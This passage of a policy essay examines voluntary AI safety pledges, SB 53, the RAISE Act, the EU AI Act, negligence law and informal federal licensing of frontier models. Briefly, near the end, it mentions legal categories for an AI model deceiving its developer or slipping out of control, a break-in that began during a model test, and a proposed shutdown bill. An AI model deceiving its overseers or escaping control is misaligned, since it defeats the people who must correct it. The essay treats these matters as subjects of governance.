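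Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The average for that commitment is 17% in the paper's abstract and 23% in its results, apparently because Palantir, a data analysis company, gets no points in one count and full marks in the other. Either average is poor for such an important promise, because someone who steals a dangerous model can also remove its safeguards. The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half the companies made no models that produce either and got their points automatically.

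Only Google and Inflection received the point for empowering their trust and safety teams. The other 14 companies had not shown publicly that such a team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks, such as a hazard that an engineer discovers a week before a launch.

These scores measure what companies disclose rather than how safe they are. A company that publishes a description of its security scores higher than one that has better security but doesn't describe it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. A company may have good reasons to keep quiet about security in particular. A score can also make a company look better than it is. Meta received a point for protecting children because it works with child safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some sexual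 exploitation.

The study also can't show whether the pledge changed anything. Every company received the point for reporting what its models can do, which any company selling a product would want to do anyway. Measuring the pledge's effect would require knowing how the companies would have behaved without it. So the study doesn't establish that the companies kept about half their promises, or that the White House got them to do half of what it asked.

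For the second premise, the lack of monitoring matters more than the scores. The Biden White House said it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities", but it set up no way to check whether the companies kept their commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic later signed agreements that let the government's new AI Safety Institute test their models directly, and they were the only companies to receive the point for sharing information with the government.

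Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges be precise, fit each company's role and let the public verify the results. The 2026 accord mostly does not follow this advice. It gives the same brief instructions to Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, as to OpenAI. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the FTC, says the accord also lacks the specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports that companies accepted under Biden. It does improve on the 2023 pledge by bringing in outside auditors and assigning a board committee to listen to them. But if the auditors' reports stay private, a future study like Wang and colleagues' would again have to rely on what the companies choose to publish.

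Five of the six companies that signed in 2026 are in the sample, and they average 71%. The sixth, xAI, had not signed the 2023 commitments. So the president dealt mostly with companies that had a better record of disclosure than their peers.

### A temporary measure, three years on

Pledges may simply be a stopgap. Legislation takes years while AI models improve in months, so a government that wants some protection in the meantime asks companies for promises. On this explanation, officials never meant to make companies permanently responsible for safety.

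The 2023 commitments fit this well. The companies said they intended to keep them until regulations covering the same issues took effect. Ben Buchanan, who helped write that pledge, told Sanger that "we recognised in 2023 that voluntary pledges alone would not be enough", and that this was why Biden followed up with an executive order. The order came in October 2023, three months after the pledge, which is consistent with the government regarding the pledge as temporary.

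But Trump repealed the order after less than 15 months, while the pledges remained in place. Governments then collected more of them. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that the declaration from the 2026 summit in New Delhi stresses "industry-led voluntary measures", whereas the first summit, in 2023, had focused heavily on safety. The White House accord followed in September and the Paris Call in November.

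Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, still describes the accord as a stopgap before federal legislation, but adds that Trump still opposes such legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had made an earlier set of legislative proposals obsolete and that consensus was hard to reach. The signatories accept that it "may make sense" to turn the four layers into law over time, but unlike in 2023, they do not describe the pledge as lasting only until there is a law.

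They also seem to disagree about what they signed. Amodei called the accord "a start", and Zuckerberg said it wasn't the only thing they would ever do. Sacks treated it as a reason no new law was needed.

Three years of renewals have weakened the stopgap explanation without refuting it. It still describes what Buchanan and his colleagues were trying to do, and a slow legislature can make any temporary measure last. It explains the 2026 accord less well, because the president who signed it had already removed a binding rule and was not trying to replace it. Both explanations can be true, since a government can assign a duty to companies temporarily, and the next administration can be content to keep the arrangement permanently.

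How much the delay matters depends on what happens during it. Wildeford compares AI with dams. In 1911, when dam safety was still voluntary in Pennsylvania, a dam at Austin collapsed and killed 78 people, and the state soon passed its first dam safety law. Legislators learned from the disaster, and most people survived to benefit from the law. Wildeford warns that the worst AI disasters might not leave a chance to learn from them in this way. David Robinson, who recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, points out that the time between model generations is now "measured in weeks" and says the accord is no substitute for hard law.

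### Flexibility and the Federal Trade Commission

Defenders of pledges have a reasonable case, beginning with how hard it is to write good rules for a technology that hardly anyone understands. Wildeford cites the National Environmental Policy Act, an American law whose reviews can take four or five years and have delayed clean energy projects. A pledge lets companies try several methods, and legislators can later adopt those that worked. For example, airlines voluntarily adopted safety practices and technical standards that later became the basis of federal aviation rules. Wang and colleagues, who are critical of the 2023 pledge, agree that voluntary measures let companies experiment and use one approach across countries with different laws. Voluntary measures also let a company aim for something other than the lowest legal risk.

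The Cato Institute sees similar advantages in the accord. Auditors may discover a faulty process before it harms anyone, and because companies can choose auditors without a government licence, the accord avoids the usual problems of licensing. This freedom is also the main weakness, because a company that dislikes an auditor's findings can hire a different one the next year. Graham Steele, a former assistant secretary at the Treasury, warns that internal teams and hired evaluators are vulnerable to undue pressure.

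Cato's more interesting argument is that a public promise may be enforceable even though nobody passed a law about it. The FTC doesn't need a rule about AI safety to act against a company that deceives consumers, but it does need a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had, the FTC would have a fairly simple case.

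Most breaches would be harder to prove. If the auditor did come but spent two days on a job that needed two months, the company could reply that it promised an independent assessment and got one. It would be even harder to prove that a company had broken a promise of "robust" controls, because the company could say it sincerely thought they were robust. Consumer protection also deals mainly with harm to customers, whereas the victims of an epidemic might never have used the product.

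Courts could also make a widely adopted pledge the standard of reasonable care in negligence cases, because judges often look at what similar companies do when deciding whether a company was careless. That standard might apply even to a company that never signed. This would help with one gap Cato identifies, that a new developer could ignore the accord altogether. But a court can settle the question only after somebody has suffered harm and sued.

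After the White House lunch, the FTC announced that it was investigating several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, over possible harm to consumers. It isn't clear whether the accord will play any part in this. Duball notes that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he mentioned the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC.

If the FTC did punish companies for breaking the accord, the arrangement would come close to enforced self-regulation. The important difference is that the law would not require any company to make a promise. The FTC could enforce a promise of a full audit by March, with published results, but it could do almost nothing with a promise only to take safety seriously. Companies' lawyers will presumably see this as a reason to keep the next pledge vague.

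## Whether voluntary policies replace public regulation or lead to it

The substitution claim is that voluntary policies take the place of new or stricter public regulation. Nobody can observe a United States in which AI companies never published a safety policy or signed a pledge, so the evidence has to be indirect.

The easiest evidence to find that voluntary policies replace regulation is that companies made promises just before a bill stalled. This evidence is weak, because a frightening incident can prompt a pledge and a bill in the same month without either affecting the other. Lawmakers citing the promises when they oppose a bill is stronger evidence, although a politician who dislikes regulation may cite them only because they make a more acceptable reason than the real one.

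Comparing legal systems is probably the best way to test whether voluntary policies replace regulation or lead to it. A few companies publish the same safety policies worldwide but face different laws from the US federal government, California and the European Union. If the policies kept regulation away, they should have had much the same effect in all three jurisdictions.

### Promises and bills in Washington

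On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025), in *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards*, explain that the order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" laws. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) points out that the order does not cancel any state law. Congress had already dropped a proposed ten-year moratorium on such laws, so Trump was using lawsuits and funding conditions to pursue what legislators had declined to enact.

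The order shows that the administration wanted less regulation, but it doesn't depend on voluntary policies, and its stated aim is American dominance in AI. A government that thinks regulation slows the country down would attack state laws even if no company had adopted a voluntary policy.

The link to voluntary promises is clearer in the White House accord of September 29, 2026. That morning Trump refused to support "guardrails" on AI, according to Associated Press' *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). After lunch with the executives, he said they had broadly agreed on "self-regulation", and that "we automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice, the FBI, all of that". Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson, who was also there, promised "steady hands"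 but no legislation. David Sacks, the former AI czar, praised the accord partly because it needed no new law. The substitution claim predicts statements like these.

Congress also had a bill that the accord could replace, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced on July 23. It would require developers of the largest models to publish information about them, write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent organisations. But Congress was slow well before the accord. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that 11 related bills had cleared committee by mid-September and none had reached the House floor. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

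Work on the bill also continued after the accord. On November 19, Trahan outlined a stricter version, which would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. The original would have barred states from adding their own duties in areas such as audits and incident reporting, whereas Trahan's version would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte has not agreed to these changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

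By then the Democrats had won both chambers. They will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, still too few to override a veto. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists mandatory incident reports and continuous independent evaluation among the leading proposals, but finds no agreement on whether a federal law should override state laws.

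The evidence from Washington is mixed. The president and his allies have treated developers' promises as a substitute for a statute. Congress as a whole has not, and its failure to pass one seems to be due more to its usual slowness and the dispute over state laws than to those promises.

### What OpenAI has asked for

Companies that make promises to avoid regulation might also support strict laws only while those laws seem unlikely to pass. OpenAI's record seems to roughly fit this pattern. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke those licences. Two years later, he told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful AI would be disastrous for American leadership. In June 2026 the Trump administration pressed OpenAI to limit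 its new GPT-5.6 models to customers vetted by the government. OpenAI complied but said it did not believe this should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

The change has other explanations, none of which depends on OpenAI's own safety policy. In 2023 OpenAI was well ahead, and a licensing requirement might have hurt its rivals more. By 2025 the president was hostile to regulation, and companies had reasons to agree with him in public. Altman may also have changed his mind.

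OpenAI doesn't oppose every law. Anthropic and OpenAI both took part in negotiations over an Illinois law that will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, calls the approach "reverse federalism" because similar state laws could create a national standard before Congress acts. The same article cites the reporter Rebecca Kern, who expects the companies to be less resistant to a federal bill based on these laws because they helped shape the requirements.

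OpenAI's recent position is therefore fairly consistent. It objects to a government deciding whether a model may be released, but accepts a duty to describe and check what it already does. If other companies think the same way, their voluntary policies may affect the content of a law more than whether one is passed.

### Promises that became duties

California is the clearest case against the substitution claim. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. His objection did not rest on companies' promises. A narrower bill, SB 53, followed in January 2025, and Newsom signed it that September.

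In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature acknowledges that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but finds that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. It concludes that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" is necessary. Lawmakers therefore cited voluntary policies as a reason to legislate, the opposite of what we would expect from the substitution claim.

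New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act imposes similar duties. The EU's AI Act gives developers of the most capable general-purpose models four broadly worded duties. A code of practice, which companies helped to draft and may choose to sign, explains how to meet them. A company that doesn't sign has to show its compliance in some other way.

| Law | Main duties | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | In force? |
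|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Write, publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | The attorney general, who alone can sue for the penalty | $1 million per violation | Since January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | From January 1, 2027 |
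| European Union, AI Act | Evaluate models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect models from theft | The European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |

New York's office can also make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so its requirements could become more detailed without a new statute.

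The laws differ in which models and risks they cover. SB 53 applies in full to developers with revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The European computing threshold is ten times lower. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, cites estimates from May 2026 that three models exceed the Californian threshold and about fifteen more exceed the European one. The European code also covers risks to society, such as large-scale manipulation, which the American laws leave out.

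This comparison counts against a strong version of the substitution claim. Lawmakers in all these places could see the same policies from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but the law ranged from large fines in Europe to no federal statute in the United States. Local politics must explain most of the difference. The test is imperfect because European negotiators settled the outline of their Act in December 2023, when few companies had a safety policy that could have persuaded anyone to hold back from regulating.

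Meta fits the claim better than its rivals do. In July 2025 it refused to sign the European code, which the Commission can take into account when it enforces the Act. Fourteen months later it signed the White House accord, which carries no announced penalty. Refusing the code did not free Meta from regulation, because the Act applies to it anyway.

### Enforced self-regulation

When a law makes companies do what they had already promised, it may seem strange to ask whether the promises replaced the law. Ian Ayres, an American legal scholar, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, described such an arrangement, called enforced self-regulation, in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. Each firm writes its own rules, since it knows its business better than an official does, and a public agency approves them or sends them back as too weak. The firm employs its own inspectors, who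 must tell the agency if managers overrule them. The state can punish a breach of the firm's rules like a breach of any other law.

SB 53 follows part of this design. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to having an outside laboratory test every new model for its ability to help build biological weapons, then skips the test because a launch is running late. Before 2026 it would have faced criticism at most. Now California's attorney general can sue, because the law penalises a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". If the company also tells the public that it did the test, that is a separate violation.

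But the developer can also delete the promise from its framework before the launch, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The justification does not need an official's approval. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". California therefore leaves out the step in which an agency can send weak rules back.

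SB 53 leaves the developers it covers responsible for deciding what counts as a dangerous capability, which safeguards are good enough and whether a model is ready. The state requires each developer to put these decisions in writing, follow them until it changes them, and tell the truth about them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the approach as trusting companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own practices, while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. It also defends the law as a way to gather evidence for later laws, since rules written too early might lock in bad policies.

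*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law doesn't require a developer's safety measures to be reasonable. A careless company can comply by writing an undemanding framework and following it. Even a careful company has some reason to promise less, because it can now be sued over any promise in its framework. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, so the company can keep its boldest promises out of the framework that the state enforces.

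The penalty is also small for companies of this size. In the earlier invented example, a safeguard cost $30 billion. At $1 million per violation, fines would equal that cost only after 30,000 violations. For a developer with annual sales of $100 billion, the European maximum would be $3 billion, a tenth of the cost. Companies may care more about the lawsuit than the fine, but fines of this size give them little financial reason to buy an expensive safeguard.

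SB 53 probably does more for the people inside a company. The engineer in the earlier example discovers a week before a launch that a model gives useful advice on growing a virus. If assessing such risks is part of her job, the law now protects her from retaliation when she reports a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general. A large developer must also let her report the danger anonymously inside the company, update her monthly on its response, and share such reports with its officers and directors every quarter. She still can't stop the launch, but her managers can no longer keep the problem from the board for long.

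The law requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but the loss of control over a model or the theft of one counts only if it kills or injures someone. The law also covers deception of the developer that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe, and harm from a catastrophe itself, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 may well fall outside these categories.

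California is nonetheless investigating that break-in. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in the same week as the White House accord, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta said that developers have "a moral and legal responsibility" to make sure their models do not carry out cyberattacks. He was claiming that the companies are already legally bound by some of the duties in the accord, which Trump had called morally binding. The announcement doesn't mention SB 53.

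Enforced self-regulation fits the Californian law better than substitution does. It explains why the legislature referred to existing company frameworks and left technical choices to the developers. Developers remain responsible for safety, but a public authority can now hold them to the frameworks they wrote.

### The stricter laws that did not pass

The substitution claim also covers regulation that would otherwise be stricter, and the evidence supports this part better. Legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that the bill became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

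New York gave up even more. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature first passed would have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but the final version has no such ban. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*, the amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%. A first violation could have cost a developer $10 million and a later one $30 million, but the limits are now $1 million and $3 million.

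CSIS finds that the strictest American bills failed, while those that resembled what companies were already doing became law. It suggests that the final version of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect" on New York and Massachusetts, whose bills soon moved in the same direction. Voluntary policies could have contributed by giving legislators a ready-made compromise. A proposal to make companies publish documents they already publish will meet much less opposition than a proposal to ban a model.

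This is hard to separate from ordinary lobbying. The companies would have fought strict bills whether or not they had safety policies. They also weren't the only source of pressure, since Governor Kathy Hochul approved the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, eight days after Trump's order against onerous state laws. She approved it on the condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law.

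Illinois's audit requirement shows that existing practice didn't set a firm limit either. Less than a year earlier, California had dropped a duty to get outside evaluation. Some of these bills might not have become law at all if they had been stricter, as happened with SB 1047.

Voluntary policies therefore probably made it easier to pass a law but harder to pass a strict one. CSIS cites assessments that found companies still manage these risks poorly, so a law that only makes current practice compulsory may leave much of the danger in place.

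### Reasonable care in court

SB 53 does not compensate people harmed by AI models. Only the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its framework, and National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) confirms that private individuals cannot. But the law expressly preserves existing legal duties and remedies. It also states that collective safety depends partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. An injured person can therefore still try suing for negligence.

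Negligence law governs through uncertainty, as it did for the Birmingham water company. Because no statute specifies how much testing is enough, other developers' practices are among the few things a jury can consider, and a voluntary standard can acquire legal force in this way.

The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost their barges in a storm off the east coast because they had no working radios for weather forecasts. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, so the company could argue that it had followed common practice. Judge Learned Hand held it liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Common practice is therefore evidence of reasonable care, but not conclusive proof.

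This rule can help or hurt an AI developer. If nearly every leading developer has outsiders test its models for dangerous biological knowledge, a jury may well decide that a developer who skipped the tests was careless. If hardly anyone does such tests, a developer who skipped them has a better defence, though not a complete one.

Courts disagree about how to treat a company's own rules. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), the California Supreme Court let a jury consider an employer's safety rules as evidence of what due care required. New York's highest court took a narrower view in *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), holding that breaking an internal rule is no evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than ordinary care. A claimant might therefore be able to use a breach of an AI company's safety policy as evidence in California but not in New York. Lawyers who advise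 AI companies have to consider the outcome less favourable to their clients, which gives them another reason to prefer modest policies.

The claimant has a lot more to prove. Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, the attack delays an operation, and a patient dies. The family must show that the developer owed a duty to a patient it had never dealt with, and that it failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by skipping a test that its rivals perform. They must also convince the court that the criminal's act doesn't relieve the developer of responsibility, which is easier if the test was meant to prevent such attacks.

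Causation may be the hardest part to prove. The family normally has to show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the death. Imagine 100 similar deaths, and suppose the missing safeguard would have prevented 40 of them, because the other attackers would have switched to another model. Without better evidence about individual attackers, each family can show only a 40% chance that the safeguard would have prevented the death. All 100 families lose, and the developer pays nothing for the 40 deaths it could have prevented. If the safeguard would have prevented 60 deaths, all 100 families win, and the developer also pays for the 40 that would have happened anyway.

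Businesses that lost only money when the hospital closed would usually get nothing, because courts rarely award negligence damages for financial loss without injury or property damage.

Voluntary policies and negligence law tend to support each other. A court can compare a developer's conduct with its policy, and the possibility of a lawsuit gives the developer a reason to follow the policy. Nobody inspects or licenses the developer, so this isn't public regulation, but a company that no AI statute covers can still be sued for negligence.

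### Control without published rules

The federal government's actions in June 2026 also count against the idea that it has left AI safety to the companies. In April, Anthropic had decided not to release its Mythos model to the public because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software. The White House became worried about such models, and Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, spoke of making sure that future ones were "proven safe" before release.

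The executive order that Trump signed in early June was much milder. It proposed a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. As the legal website Just Security explains, the order disclaims any mandatory licensing and cites no statute that could support it. To require a licence for every model, a president would need an existing law or a new one from Congress.

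Existing export control law could serve a similar purpose. On June 12, the Commerce Department barred people who were not American citizens from using Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were citizens, and restored them on July 1. Americans therefore also lost access for almost three weeks. Two weeks after the withdrawal, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

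Several commentators concluded that these events had created a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the supposedly voluntary order had set up an involuntary system of approval before release. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, argues that the OpenAI case showed the government had not merely singled out Anthropic. An October analysis in Lawfare also describes a de facto licensing system and says that it leaves many questions open. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished the early-access framework in early August but did not publish it.

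This process falls somewhat short of licensing. An ordinary licensing agency publishes its criteria, tells applicants what evidence to submit, gives reasons for a refusal and usually allows an appeal. Anthropic could not have looked up in May what would make its models acceptable in June, and OpenAI could learn little from Anthropic's experience except that the government was willing to act.

Secrecy also makes it hard to tell why officials acted. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system "arbitrary" and suggests that security concerns weren't the main reason. The administration had been feuding with Anthropic for almost a year over limits the company wanted on military uses of its models. That suggestion may be unfair, since models that can find thousands of security flaws are a real concern, and officials soon made a similar request to OpenAI. If the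 criteria were published, outsiders could check the decisions against them.

A government that can take a company's best product off the market is still governing, but selectively. It leaves most safety decisions to the companies and steps in when a particular model alarms it. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls this a "shadow AI policy", made up of interventions in individual cases without clear rules. The British governments Garland described behaved a little like this when they alternated between asking others to prevent crime and punishing offenders more harshly.

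Ayres and Braithwaite thought that self-regulation works best when a regulator can fall back on severe penalties. They pictured a pyramid, with persuasion at the bottom, then warnings and fines, and the loss of a licence at the top. A firm that cooperates stays near the bottom. But the threat of penalties improves a firm's conduct only if the firm knows what will move it up the pyramid and what will bring it back down. In June, the federal government went almost straight from a voluntary framework to an order that removed two models, with no published list of the steps between.

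Bentham would have had a similar complaint, since a developer cannot plan around rules it has never seen. The uncertainty also makes cooperation less voluntary, since a company that has watched the government remove a rival's models is unlikely to refuse a request for early access.

Federal officials have kept a strong power over individual models even without a federal statute, so voluntary policies are not the only control on companies. The substitution claim is therefore partly wrong about the federal government. A statute could limit how officials use this power as well as what companies do.

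Some bills before Congress would move in that direction. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a proposal to let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Companies could at least read beforehand which systems and incidents the law covers. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which began during a test of an unreleased model. But as drafted, the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others.
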